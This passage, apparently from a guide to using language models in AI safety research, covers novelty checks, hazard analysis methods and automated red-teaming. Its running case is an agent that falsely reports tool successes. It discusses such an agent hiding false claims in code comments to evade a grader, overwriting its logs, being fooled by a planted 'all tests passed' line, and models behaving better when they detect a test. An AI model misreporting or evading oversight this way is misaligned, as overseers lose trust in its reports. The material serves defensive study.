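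Automatic checks did badly, mostly because they couldn't find the source. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals and measured how many copies each method caught:

| What the checker had | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal and its source paper | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| The proposal and a literature search | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| The proposal alone | 1.3% | 32.7% |

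Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, and OpenScholar, an academic search system, caught none of the 36 copies tried on them. GPT-4o may have done best because it wrote the copies. Every item in the test was a copy, so these figures measure recall but not the rate of false alarms. The models are also two years old. Current ones search better, but Zyskind's withheld papers show that the weakness remains.

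### Grading how new an idea is

Many systems that generate ideas ask a model to grade novelty or to pick the more novel of two ideas. This is harder than asking whether somebody has studied a question, because the model must also judge how much the idea adds. Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, tested six models as novelty judges on submissions to ICLR 2026. They kept highly rated papers only if most reviewers had praised their originality and none had disputed it, and poorly rated papers only if most had disputed it and none had praised it. They also paired the praised papers with ideas that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had generated from only the name of a research area.

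Small changes in wording changed many of the verdicts. One version of the prompt stated that conference reviewers had found one of the two ideas novel and the other not, and the judge had to identify the novel one. When Sternlicht and colleagues removed the sentence about the reviewers, GPT-5.4's accuracy on pairs with a generated idea fell by 52.6 percentage points, to below 50%, and its verdict changed on 55.8% of the pairs. The researchers had assumed that the generated ideas were less novel, and a professor who checked 30 pairs agreed every time. The instability doesn't depend on that assumption, though, because two opposite verdicts on the same pair can't both be right.

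Searching the literature helped only modestly and sometimes made judgments worse. One judge correctly accepted an idea that joined two concepts, then rejected it as a combination of existing ingredients after the search returned a separate paper on each concept. In another case, a judge correctly classified an idea as a combination of known components, then reversed its verdict because none of the retrieved papers contained the whole combination.

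These results look much worse than Zyskind's 89% to 99%. Most of the judges were older models, but they were also asked a different question, which probably explains more of the gap. Zyskind tested both kinds of prompt on the same material, with the answering papers withheld, and measured how often models scored a studied research question as closer to "already done" than an open one. Guessing would give 50%. The models' stated probabilities of prior study ranked the two correctly 84% of the time, while their novelty grades on a five-point scale did so 52% of the time. Asking for the probability is therefore the better way to check whether a project is redundant.

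For the team in the invented case, the publishable version of its favoured hypothesis might be: does training an agent on examples of admitted tool failures also reduce false reports after kinds of failure that were not in the examples? A search for "honesty about tools" could miss a paper on "faithful execution traces". The team can ask a model to describe the question in the vocabulary of several neighbouring fields, search with each description, and then send the closest papers back one at a time in full:

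> Here is a research question and the full text of a paper. List the question's setting, method, outcome and study design. For each, quote the passage of the paper that covers it, or write "not covered". Then state whether the paper answers the question, yes or no, with a probability.

The quotations let a person check the comparison in a few minutes. Someone on the team should still read the closest paper, because the models misdescribe that one most often.

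### Expert ratings of promise

If an idea is new, the next step is usually to ask experts whether it looks worth doing. A 2024 study by Si and colleagues did this on a large scale. Forty-nine researchers each wrote an idea on one of seven topics in language-model research, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced ideas on the same topics. The study removed duplicates from the model's ideas and ranked the rest with a tournament. A model then rewrote all the proposals in one style so that the prose would not reveal the author. Finally, 79 researchers wrote 298 reviews without knowing where the ideas came from, scoring each idea from 1 to 10.

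The reviewers rated the model's ideas as significantly more novel than the human ones. They also seemed to find the model's ideas slightly less feasible, but the study was too small to establish that. All the ideas concerned prompting (wording or sequencing requests to a language model), which takes few resources to test and is covered extensively in language models' training data. The novelty result also looks weaker after Gupta and Pruthi's work. Of the four example proposals that Si and colleagues had released from their system, one scored 5 for copying and another scored 4, both with the source authors' agreement. Reviewers who aren't looking for a source can judge an idea to be new because its description is unfamiliar.

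Si and colleagues also tested whether a model could do the rating. Given pairs of ICLR papers rewritten as proposals, one accepted and one rejected, Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the accepted one 71.4% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. But when one of the researchers chose the best 49 ideas by hand from the same pool, only 17 were among the model's own top 49. The ICLR test also measured agreement with reviewers who had seen experimental results, which is quite different from predicting whether an untried idea will work.

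### Scores before and after the work

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas from the earlier study. Each researcher was randomly assigned one idea on a topic they had chosen. Nineteen of the ideas came from people and 24 from the model. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out their idea and wrote a short paper about it. They could change experimental details such as the dataset, but not the core method. A new group of 58 reviewers then scored the papers and code, again without knowing who had thought of each idea.

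| Mean score (1 to 10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The model's ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before the work was done and lower on all four afterwards. Their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on every measure, but with 43 projects, none of the differences in the final scores was statistically significant. The study therefore shows that the first reviewers overrated the model's ideas relative to the human ones, but not that the human ideas were better.

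Much of the fall seems to come from reviewers having more information once the work was done. Beforehand, they often assumed that the method would succeed and asked whether success would be interesting. Afterwards, they had measurements and could see missing baselines and heavy computing requirements that had not been obvious from the proposal. Some of the model's plans were also unrealistic. One relied on a dataset that did not exist, and six included evaluations by human judges, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring. Leaving out those six ideas did not change the result.

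Other explanations are harder to exclude. The researchers spent less time on the model's ideas, 94 hours on average compared with 113, although reviewers rated the code equally good and the projects equally faithful to the original proposals. The two "effectiveness" scores also measure different things, since the first is a prediction and the second describes a result. This difference affects both groups, so it can explain a general decline more easily than a larger decline for the model's ideas.

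The experiment tested prompting ideas from a mid-2024 model, so it isn't direct evidence of what current models would propose. A more lasting concern is that reviewers may not be good at recognising promising ideas. If they were, the ideas they scored highly before the work should have tended to do well afterwards within each group. For the model's ideas, the correlation between overall scores before and after the work was −0.09, and for effectiveness it was 0.17. For the human ideas, the correlations were 0.16 and 0.02. With so few projects, all four are compatible with a true correlation of 0.3, but none gives much reason to expect a high one.

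### Forecasting which idea will work

If experts struggle to predict results, a model trained on thousands of past results might do better. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two research ideas would perform better on a set of benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI methods. Models without special training, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did no better than guessing, even when they could retrieve papers.

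Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained small models to predict which of two research methods would perform better. They collected 11,488 pairs of methods from public leaderboards, removed the results from the descriptions, and labelled the method that had scored higher. A prediction counted as correct only if the model chose the right method in both orders of presentation, so random guessing would score 25%. A trained version of Qwen3-8B, small enough to run on a single graphics card, scored 77.1%. GPT-5, without this training, scored 61.1%.

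The advantage almost disappeared outside language research. On 705 pairs from fields such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, the best trained version scored 49% and GPT-5 scored 46%. One likely reason is that Mule and colleagues split the methods within each leaderboard between training and testing. The model never trained on the test methods, but it could learn which kinds of method tend to win on a particular benchmark. However, a trained version also scored 67% on a separate set of pairs that Wen and colleagues built, so it did learn something more general.

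Every method in the training data had worked well enough for somebody to publish a score, and the descriptions came from finished papers. A team choosing among a model's untested proposals has vaguer descriptions and many more ideas that will fail. Mule and colleagues have not tested their forecaster on such proposals. The reasons a forecaster gives also need checking separately from its accuracy. One version learned to justify its choices by claiming that the winning idea was more recent, although the descriptions contained no dates.

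A forecaster could still help a group that tests many variants of a method on the same few benchmarks. It would help the team in the invented case less, because that team has no scored record of past explanations for why agents stop making false reports.

### Picking the best-scored idea

Picking the top-scoring idea from a long list helps less than most people expect when scores are only modestly good at predicting results. Suppose a team scores 100 ideas and pursues the one with the highest score, and that scores and results are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.3. The highest score will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, on average. An idea's expected result, in standard deviations from the mean, is its score in the same units multiplied by the correlation, so the chosen idea's expected result is 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75 standard deviations above the mean.

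The idea that looked exceptional will probably turn out to be somewhat above average. Its actual result varies around 0.75 with a standard deviation of about 0.95, so it has roughly a 22% chance of doing worse than the average idea on the list. Even if the scores are right on average, the team will still be disappointed, because picking the highest score favors ideas whose scores are too high by chance.

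| Ideas scored | Average highest score | Expected result if r = 0.3 | Expected result if r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 1.94 |

Increasing the number of ideas from 100 to 1,000 raises the expected result from 0.75 to 0.97, while doubling the correlation from 0.3 to 0.6 would raise it to 1.50. Adding judges can increase the correlation, but only to the extent that their errors differ. The figure of 0.3 is an assumption and may be too high. With the correlation of 0.17 that the execution study measured for the effectiveness of the model's ideas, the winner of 100 would have an expected result of only 0.43.

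This effect doesn't fully explain the fall in the execution study, because the researchers were given ideas at random rather than ideas that reviewers had scored highly. A related effect may have contributed, because the model's ideas were selected from a larger set before the reviewers saw them, while each human writer submitted one idea. If that selection favoured the same attractive wording that the reviewers liked, the model's ideas would have looked better than they were.

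Testing several ideas helps more than generating a longer list. If the team tests the five highest-scored ideas out of 100 and keeps the one that works best, its expected result is about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, assuming the tests measure results accurately. Picking the five at random would give about 1.2. Even a weak ranking is therefore useful if the team uses it to choose several ideas to test, rather than only the top one.

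In the invented case, the team can test three of the four rival hypotheses with existing logs. It has no reason to rank these three, because checking them all would take less time than arguing over which is most plausible. The fourth, that the agent learned to admit only the kinds of failure in the training examples, may need new trials, so it is useful to judge how promising it is first. The team can judge this better after the other three tests. If they showed that the agent had only stopped mentioning its tools, there would be little point in testing how far its honesty extends.

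## Listing attack scenarios and hazards

The team also needs a list of what could go wrong, because the rival hypotheses only concern why false reports fell in its 240 trials. Even if the favoured hypothesis is right, the agent could start making false reports again when customers give it longer tasks, or an outsider could trick it into reporting a success that never happened.

Simply asking a model to list hazards often produces a list that is hard to use. Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* warns that such answers tend to be inconsistently structured and hard to trace. Safety and security engineers have more systematic methods, which divide a system or an argument into parts and apply the same questions to every part. If a model follows one of these methods, readers can see when it skips a question.

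### STRIDE

Threat modelling means working out how someone might attack a system before anyone does. In STRIDE, a widely used method, the analyst looks for threats in six categories: spoofing (posing as someone or something else), tampering (altering data), repudiation (denying an action that no record can prove), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining rights the attacker should not have).

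For the agent in the invented case, a spoofing threat would be a web page that imitates the test tool's output. Tampering could mean that someone edits the test script so that it always prints "all tests passed". The agent's ability to overwrite its own logs would be a repudiation threat, because nobody could then prove what the tool reported.

Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026), in *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, tested whether models can apply the categories. They described six known threats to 5G phone networks and asked eight small open models which categories each threat belonged to. Varying the prompt and the sampling method gave 52 configurations. The best one, Llama 3.1 8B with four worked examples in the prompt, gave 11 of the 14 correct labels and 7 wrong ones. Its recall was 79% and its precision 61%, which combine to give an F1 score of 69%.

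Even 69% is less impressive than it sounds, because ticking all six categories for every threat would have scored 56% (calculated from the study's counts). Only 8 of the 52 configurations did better than that. One of the smallest models nearly ticked everything, giving 29 of the 30 possible labels in its usable answers. Extra training on telecommunications or security texts didn't help consistently, and no model ever replied that it couldn't decide.

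The models in the study labelled only six threats that people had already found, which is a different task from listing new ones. Grofsky (2025) came closer to listing new threats with AegisShield, a tool that generated over 8,000 STRIDE threats for 15 case studies in which experts had listed 243. The generated threats were similar in meaning to the experts' threats, according to a program that compares texts, but similar threats can still be wrong.

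### HAZOP guide words

A study of chemical plants shows how large this difference can be. It used a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the process industries. A team goes through a plant section by section and combines a guide word, such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse", "part of" or "other than", with a quantity such as flow or pressure. "No" and "flow" might give "no coolant reaches the reactor". The team then records possible causes, consequences and safeguards. Liang and Sin (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation*, describe the work as highly labour-intensive, which explains the interest in using a model for it.

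The guide words also apply to information. For the test result that the tool passes to the agent, "no" could mean an empty log, "part of" could mean a log that stops before the crash message, and "other than" could mean a log from an earlier run.

*Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* compared worksheets from four models, including Gemini and Llama, with one that experts had prepared. All four scored above 86% for similarity to the experts' text, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid. Gemini wrote the most scenarios, an average of 34 per worksheet, so about 7 to 13 of them would have been valid.

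A high similarity score is weak evidence that a list is sound, including AegisShield's list of threats, because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning. "Flow stops because the valve is stuck open" would be a sensible entry if "open" were "closed". The safeguards the models listed were also mostly procedural, so a team that relied on them might end up with many written instructions for staff and few devices that work when staff forget the instructions. Llama produced a worksheet for about one cent, so nearly all of the cost is in finding the valid entries.

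### Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis

HAZOP starts from deviations, but a system can also cause harm when every part works as designed. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, addresses unsafe interactions between parts. The analyst first names the losses to prevent and the hazards, which in STPA are states of the whole system that can lead to a loss. The next step is to map who or what controls each part. From this map, the analyst derives unsafe control actions and then the constraints that would prevent them. For a car's automatic emergency brake, the chain might be:

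1. **Loss:** someone is injured.
2. **Hazard:** the car is too close to an obstacle to stop in time.
3. **Unsafe control action:** the brake controller does not brake when there is an obstacle ahead.
4. **Constraint:** the controller must brake before the distance to an obstacle falls below the car's stopping distance.

The analyst looks for four types of unsafe control action: the controller fails to act, acts when it shouldn't, acts at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops too soon or continues too long.

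In early tests, ChatGPT was useful but unreliable. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, had an analyst discuss possible causes of hazards with ChatGPT for three versions of a simple system. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, reports that they found useful information in 64% of the responses. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, used ChatGPT to apply STPA to an emergency brake and an electricity system, and concluded that it might be inadequate without human intervention. Siddique also cites Charalampidou and colleagues, who found that experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 wrote. The two figures could describe output of similar quality, because a response can contain useful information and still need correction.

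Some of the errors came from misunderstanding the method. In a 2024 exercise presented in the slides *Using ChatGPT for STPA*, a person asked ChatGPT for the hazards of a satellite, then asked again with a reminder of the required form. ChatGPT answered that the satellite's "onboard processing unit fails to execute command and control operations correctly". That is a fault in one component and a possible cause of a hazard, whereas a hazard is a state of the whole satellite, such as being on a collision course. None of ChatGPT's hazards met the definition in the STPA handbook. A year later, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, still found weaknesses in the analyses ChatGPT and Gemini produced on their own, although ChatGPT's were generally more comprehensive.

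A program can make it harder for a model to skip steps. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built a tool that creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe action. The model must fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply. On three systems (an emergency brake, a medical infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing), Claude Sonnet 4 filled an average of 183 slots per system with unsafe control actions, compared with 45 for GPT-4o. Nobody checked how many of these entries were valid.

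The grid of slots can also look complete when it isn't. A model lists the controllers without such a grid, and if it leaves out the mechanic who can switch off the brake, the program creates no slots for the mechanic. When DeepSeek-V3's answers for eight slots broke off partway, the tool recorded them as "not applicable" and kept a note of the failure, so someone who only counted empty slots would have found none.

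Specific instructions seem to help. Tetteh and colleagues wrote 20 requests designed to provoke faults such as invented citations and skipped types, and scored the answers from 0 to 2. Adding 21 detailed rules to the prompt raised the mean score from 1.03 to 1.85. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference.

### Defeaters

An assurance case is a structured argument, with claims and evidence, that a system is safe or secure enough to use. A defeater is a reason why part of that argument may fail. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a drone can fly safely in the current wind, with the defeater "Unless unexpected wind shear or turbulence occurs at higher altitudes".

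*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (Shahandashti, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2024) describes three kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater, such as the turbulence example, gives a reason why the claim could be false. An undermining defeater gives a reason to doubt the evidence, such as a faulty wind gauge. An undercutting defeater gives a reason why the evidence, even if sound, may not support the claim. For example, the drone may have passed its wind tests without cargo but now have to carry a parcel.

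GPT-4 Turbo answered questions about these definitions well, but the study didn't test it on a real assurance case. *CoDefeater* (Gohar and Lutz, 2024) tested the older GPT-3.5 on claims from two real cases, one about the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams and one about a drone's battery. Analysts had already written 123 defeaters for these claims. GPT-3.5 fully matched more than half of them, partly matched more than a third and missed 17 (14%).

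This is better recall than one might expect from a 2023 model that had only the text of each claim. However, Gohar and Lutz did not report what share of the generated defeaters was worth keeping, and some were redundant or far-fetched, such as those about budget constraints. When they asked for more defeaters in the battery case, they found five useful ones that the analysts had overlooked. One was that the drone might use extra power dodging interference. GPT-3.5 gave the example of attacks by birds, which are quite common.

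The 17 misses are more worrying than their number suggests, because GPT-3.5 often missed the same kind of defeater, one that questions an assumption built into the claim. For example, one claim about the collider concerned what happens when a 10 MHz signal disappears. The analysts had asked whether this was the right signal to monitor, since a similar one might be mistaken for it, but GPT-3.5 did not raise this question.

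Judging defeaters is difficult for people too. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, examined how two safety experts had scored 171 model-written defeaters from a 2024 study. The experts gave separate scores for what the flaw was, where it occurred and why it was a problem. In a case about a car's cruise control, their "why" scores matched for 42 of 75 defeaters (56%), when chance would have produced about 57%. Agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect, ranged from −0.02 to 0.44. The experts gave most entries the top score, which leaves little room for agreement beyond chance. Even so, a different pair could have produced quite different validity figures.

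### Faults to look for

Most of these accuracy figures are for models from 2023 and 2024. The papers from 2026 don't update them, because Pourhanifeh and colleagues tested small models, mostly from 2024, and Tetteh and colleagues counted unsafe control actions without checking them. None of the studies shows what share of the hazards listed by a current frontier model are valid. A team can get its own figure by having someone who knows the system check a random sample. If 12 of 30 entries are valid, the rate is 40%, with a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

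Generic entries are the easiest fault to notice. One of the defeaters that Rohlinger and colleagues examined was that the effectiveness of a "black box" radar system is "uncertain", which would be true of almost any system with a radar. A quick test is to replace the system's name with another product's. If the entry still makes sense, it contains nothing specific to the original system. Some of this checking can be automated. The tool from Tetteh and colleagues, for example, flags vague words such as "adequate" and "timely" in safety constraints.

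Entries can also be specific but ignore where people use the system. In Siddique's example, a robot arm that moves unexpectedly is a minor problem in a supervised factory cell but a critical one in the home of a person with dementia, who may not understand the warning signal. A model trained mostly on text about factory robots may leave out such a user. Giving the model incident reports, configuration files and a description of the users should help. Siddique's argument that documents can't fully replace experience of how systems fail in practice is plausible but untested.

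Invalid entries take longer to find because they often sound technical. They are easier to check if the model is asked to list each step between the cause and the harm, since a reader can look for the step that couldn't happen.

Omissions are the hardest fault to notice. Siddique points out that before a system is in use, nobody can verify that an analysis has found every failure that could cause harm. Some failures become known only through accidents years later. But it is sometimes possible to estimate how many failures an analysis has missed.

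### Estimating what is missing

Capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake, also works with two lists of hazards. Ecologists catch some fish, mark and release them, and later catch a second sample. If 60% of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about 60% of all the fish.

Suppose one list has 30 hazards, another has 20, and 12 are on both. The first list contains 12 of the second list's 20 hazards, or 60%. If it also contains 60% of all the hazards, there are 30/0.6 = 50 in total. The two lists contain 38 different hazards, so about 12 are on neither. In general, the estimated total is the product of the two list lengths divided by the number of hazards on both lists.

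| | On the second list | Not on the second list |
|---|---|---|
| **On the first list** | 12 | 18 |
| **Not on the first list** | 8 | about 12 (estimated) |

The estimate is rough with lists this short. Chapman's formula, which corrects for small samples, gives a total of 49 with a 95% confidence interval of about 37 to 61. Since the team already has 38, the number missing could be from none to about 23.

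A more serious problem is that the calculation assumes the lists are independent, meaning that a hazard on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Lists from two language models aren't independent, because the models have learned from much of the same text. They tend to list the same well-known hazards and miss the same obscure ones, much as the models in Chen and colleagues' study proposed similar research ideas.

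The estimate is too low when both models tend to miss the same hazards. Suppose a system has 100 hazards, of which 50 are in textbooks and 50 depend on local details unavailable to both models. One model lists 60% of the textbook hazards and the other independently lists 40%. On average, the lists contain 30 and 20 hazards, with 12 in common. The team would again estimate that there are 50 hazards in total and that 12 are missing from the lists, but 62 are missing. If each model also had a 10% chance of listing each local hazard, the estimate would rise to 70, still well short of 100.

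Careless counting, by contrast, inflates the estimate. If the team overlooks 4 of the 12 matches because the wording differs, the estimate rises from 50 to 75. Tetteh and colleagues found that comparing entries by shared words gave match rates 43 to 61 percentage points lower than comparing them by meaning. Invalid entries also inflate the estimate. If 8 entries on the first list and 4 on the second are invalid and none of these is shared, the valid lists have 22 and 16 entries, and the estimate falls from 50 to about 29. The team therefore needs to remove invalid entries and merge duplicates before calculating the estimate, and should then treat the result as a probable minimum.

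The estimate is more reliable when a person writes one of the two lists, because a person who works with the system knows things that the model does not. The person has to write their list before seeing the model's, since people who have read a list tend to look for more of the same. Siddique describes an arrangement that would suit the calculation well, in which analysts and the model work separately and a lead analyst combines the results.

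### Defeaters for the running case

The team in the invented case has a claim and some evidence for it, so defeaters are a natural choice. Its claim is that the training change will halve the number of false reports that customers receive. The evidence is the fall from 24 false reports to 12. The team can give a model the test script, a sample of logs and a description of how customers use the agent, along with this request:

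> Here is a claim about an agent and the evidence for it. List reasons the evidence could be unreliable, reasons it could be accurate but not support the claim, and reasons the claim could be false in use. For each, name the file, setting or event involved and describe step by step what would happen. List separately any reasons for which you cannot do this. Then list the claim's unstated assumptions and give a reason to doubt each one.

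The final instruction addresses the kind of defeater that GPT-3.5 missed in the collider case, although nobody has shown that asking directly solves the problem. The answer might include these eight defeaters:

| Kind | Defeater | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Undermining | The script counted trials that timed out as honest, and more of them timed out in the second batch | Count the timeouts in each batch |
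| Undermining | The grader read only the final answer, and the agent now makes its false claims in code comments | Search the comments for claims about tests |
| Undercutting | The trials reused tasks from the new training examples | Compare the two sets of tasks |
| Undercutting | Tools in the trials fail with a clear error message, but customers' tools often return nothing | Compare the trials with customers' logs |
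| Rebutting | Customers ask for short answers, and the agent leaves out the sentence that admits the failure | Repeat the trials with that instruction |
| Rebutting | In a long session, the failure is no longer in the text the agent can read when it writes its report | Run trials with the failure hundreds of steps before the report |
| Rebutting | Later training that rewards finished tasks reverses the change | Repeat the trials after each round of training |
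| Rebutting | Someone puts a false "all tests passed" line in a file that the agent reads | Plant such a line in a trial |

If one of the undermining defeaters is true, the improvement may never have happened. If one of the undercutting defeaters is true, the improvement may have been real in the trials but would never reach customers. The last four describe how an improvement that did reach customers could disappear. Some of these defeaters may turn out to be very unlikely, but their likelihood doesn't determine whether they belong on the list.

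The team should also record who or what proposed each defeater, which version of the agent it applies to and what would justify checking it again. Gohar and colleagues recommend keeping such details because a dismissed defeater can become relevant when the system changes. For example, the defeater about later training will need another check after every update.

To estimate how many defeaters are missing, the team can ask the colleague who maintains the test software to write a list without seeing the model's. Suppose that, after removing invalid entries and duplicates, the model's list has 18 defeaters, the colleague's has 9, and 6 are on both. The estimated total is 18 × 9/6 = 27. The team has found 21 of these, so about 6 are missing. If the three defeaters that only the colleague listed all concern the test software, the model probably knows little about that area and the estimate is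 likely to be too low. The model may also know little about how customers use the agent, which the colleague doesn't know well either. The next list should therefore come from someone who handles customer complaints rather than from a second model.

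## Ranking attack scenarios and testing them

The team in the invented case now has 21 defeaters and can't run hundreds of trials for each, so it has to choose which to test first. People usually choose by how likely each one seems.

### Why detailed scenarios seem likely

The same worry can be written as a short or a long scenario. In the short one, a customer releases broken software because the agent reported a success that never happened. In the long one, an update changes the format of the test log, the agent misreads the log as a pass, the customer rushes to meet a deadline and releases the software without anyone else reviewing it, and the broken software loses a day of orders. The long scenario may seem more likely because it is easier to picture, but it can't be more probable, since every case of it is also a case of the short one.

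Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated it in many settings, including a 1982 test of 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. The typical estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events together. Adding the invasion makes a better story because it gives a reason for the suspension, but it also makes the scenario less probable.

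Each uncertain step added to a scenario makes it less likely. If a scenario needs five independent steps and each has a 70% chance, the whole scenario has a chance of 0.7⁵, or about 17%. A reader who finds every step plausible may estimate a figure closer to 70%.

Multiplying can also make a real danger look negligible. If the steps tend to happen together, the true figure is higher than 17%, and if they always happened together, it would be 70%. An analyst who gives every plausible step 70% can lower the result to 3% by describing the same events in ten steps. There may also be several routes to the same loss, and three independent scenarios with a 17% chance each give a 42% chance that at least one happens.

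To rank scenarios, the team should compare the short versions, each of which covers all the routes to the same loss. To check whether a scenario is possible, the team still needs the scenario's steps.

Language models mostly avoid the conjunction fallacy when both statements are in front of them. In *OptimismBench* (2026), five recent models committed it in 0% to 10% of direct tests. But this may depend on how familiar the problem is. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) gave a model called Jev the original version of a conjunction problem and an edited version, 500 times each. Jev answered the original correctly every time and the edited version wrongly every time. The original is famous, so Jev may have learned its answer without learning the rule behind it.

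A team that asks about one scenario at a time also never compares the two statements directly. The team can check for the fallacy by asking about the short and long versions in separate conversations. If the long version gets the higher probability, neither number is worth using.

### Asking a model how likely a scenario is

A model can list hazards well but score them badly. In *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?* (Collier, Gruss and Abrahams, 2025), ChatGPT 3.5 assessed household products such as fire extinguishers and window blinds in November 2023. The model listed ways each product could fail and scored each failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. Engineers commonly multiply these three scores to set priorities, so scoring likelihood at 8 instead of the correct 4 doubles a hazard's priority score.

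Thirteen product-safety professionals then produced 24 assessments of the output. They rated the completeness of the hazard lists as good or better in 19 of 24 cases (79%), but the likelihood scores as poor or fair in 16 of 23 (70%). One wrote that all the hazards seemed to be "at the high end of likely". The lists also had serious gaps. For example, one expert noticed that the fire extinguisher's pressure vessel was missing. The study is small, the model is old, and the experts judged only whether the scores looked right, since nobody compared them with injury records.

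Researchers keep trying to get numerical estimates from language models because getting them from experts is slow. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), experts may need up to a month of part-time work to complete a single risk model.

Later models' estimates have come closer to the experts', but some are higher and others lower. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a model's probabilities for a ransomware scenario were within 6% of the experts' on average. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) compared panels of simulated experts with human panels. Claude Opus 4.1's estimates differed from one human panel's by an average of 12.8 percentage points and were systematically higher, though both ranked the tasks in the same order. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), senior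 specialists consistently gave higher risk scores than the models did. A team therefore can't correct a model's estimates by scaling them all up or down.

The estimates can also be inconsistent with one another. The experts in the ransomware study gave risks that rose steadily with task difficulty, while the model's went up and down. *OptimismBench* found a similar fault when it tested whether estimates moved in one direction as a contributing factor increased. The five models failed this test 28% to 33% of the time, including those that made no conjunction errors. The experts may have been more consistent because they saw all the tasks at once, and a team can give a model the same information by asking about every level in one request.

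Agreement between models is weak evidence that a number is right. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The middle 90% of their answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the same question. Kauk doesn't treat the models' answers as independent judgments, because they probably echo training data that includes published surveys. Of the models' explanations, 18% referred to surveys, experts or similar sources.

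Averaging several answers from the same model makes its estimate more repeatable, but the answers can all be wrong in the same way. In Kauk's data, averaging five answers raised the reliability of a model's estimate from 0.54 to 0.85, on a scale where 1 means that repeated measurements agree perfectly.

The team should count instead of estimating wherever it can. Customers' logs, for example, show what share of sessions are long enough for an early failure to drop out of the agent's context. The team should test the defeater about long sessions soon if that share is 20%, but can wait if it is 0.1%. A model's estimate is most useful for defeaters with no such records, mainly for sorting them into rough groups.

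### Automated red-teaming

Models can also help with testing. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang et al., 2022) introduced the procedure that most automated red-teaming still follows. One model writes test cases, the target model responds, and a judge, usually another model, decides which responses count as failures.

Perez and colleagues used it to look for offensive replies from a chatbot built on DeepMind's Gopher model. They generated 500,000 questions, and the judge classed 18,444 of the replies (3.7%) as offensive. When they trained the test-writing model to provoke such replies more often, the rate rose above 40%, but 78% of its questions contained the same word and they repeatedly exploited one weakness. The failure rate alone would make this look like a great success, so a team should also report how many different faults the failures represent.

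People and models also tend to find different failures. In an earlier collection of questions written by paid human testers, 36% were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of those from the untrained test-writer. The human testers' questions were therefore a better test of how the chatbot handled provocation, and the model's were a better test of how it handled ordinary questions.

Current tools test longer interactions. One is Petri, an open-source auditing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. A researcher describes a situation, and an automated agent holds a multi-turn conversation with the target model, playing the users and simulating the tools. Petri then scores and summarises the target's behaviour. Anthropic says it lets researchers explore many hypotheses about a model with only minutes of hands-on work for each. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test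 tool to Meridian Labs* that an independent non-profit took over Petri's development in May 2026.

Anthropic has acknowledged limits in Petri's judge, which often shares an underlying model with the target and may inherit subtle biases, such as penalising ambiguous responses too heavily (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The target may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would with real users. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 new scenarios and measures to make the tests more realistic, but a low failure rate could still be partly due to the target detecting the test.

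Simulated tools suit the team in the invented case well because the team decides in advance which tool will fail. The judge then only has to check whether the agent's report matches a known result, which is much easier than deciding whether a reply is "deceptive".

### How instructions affect what a test finds

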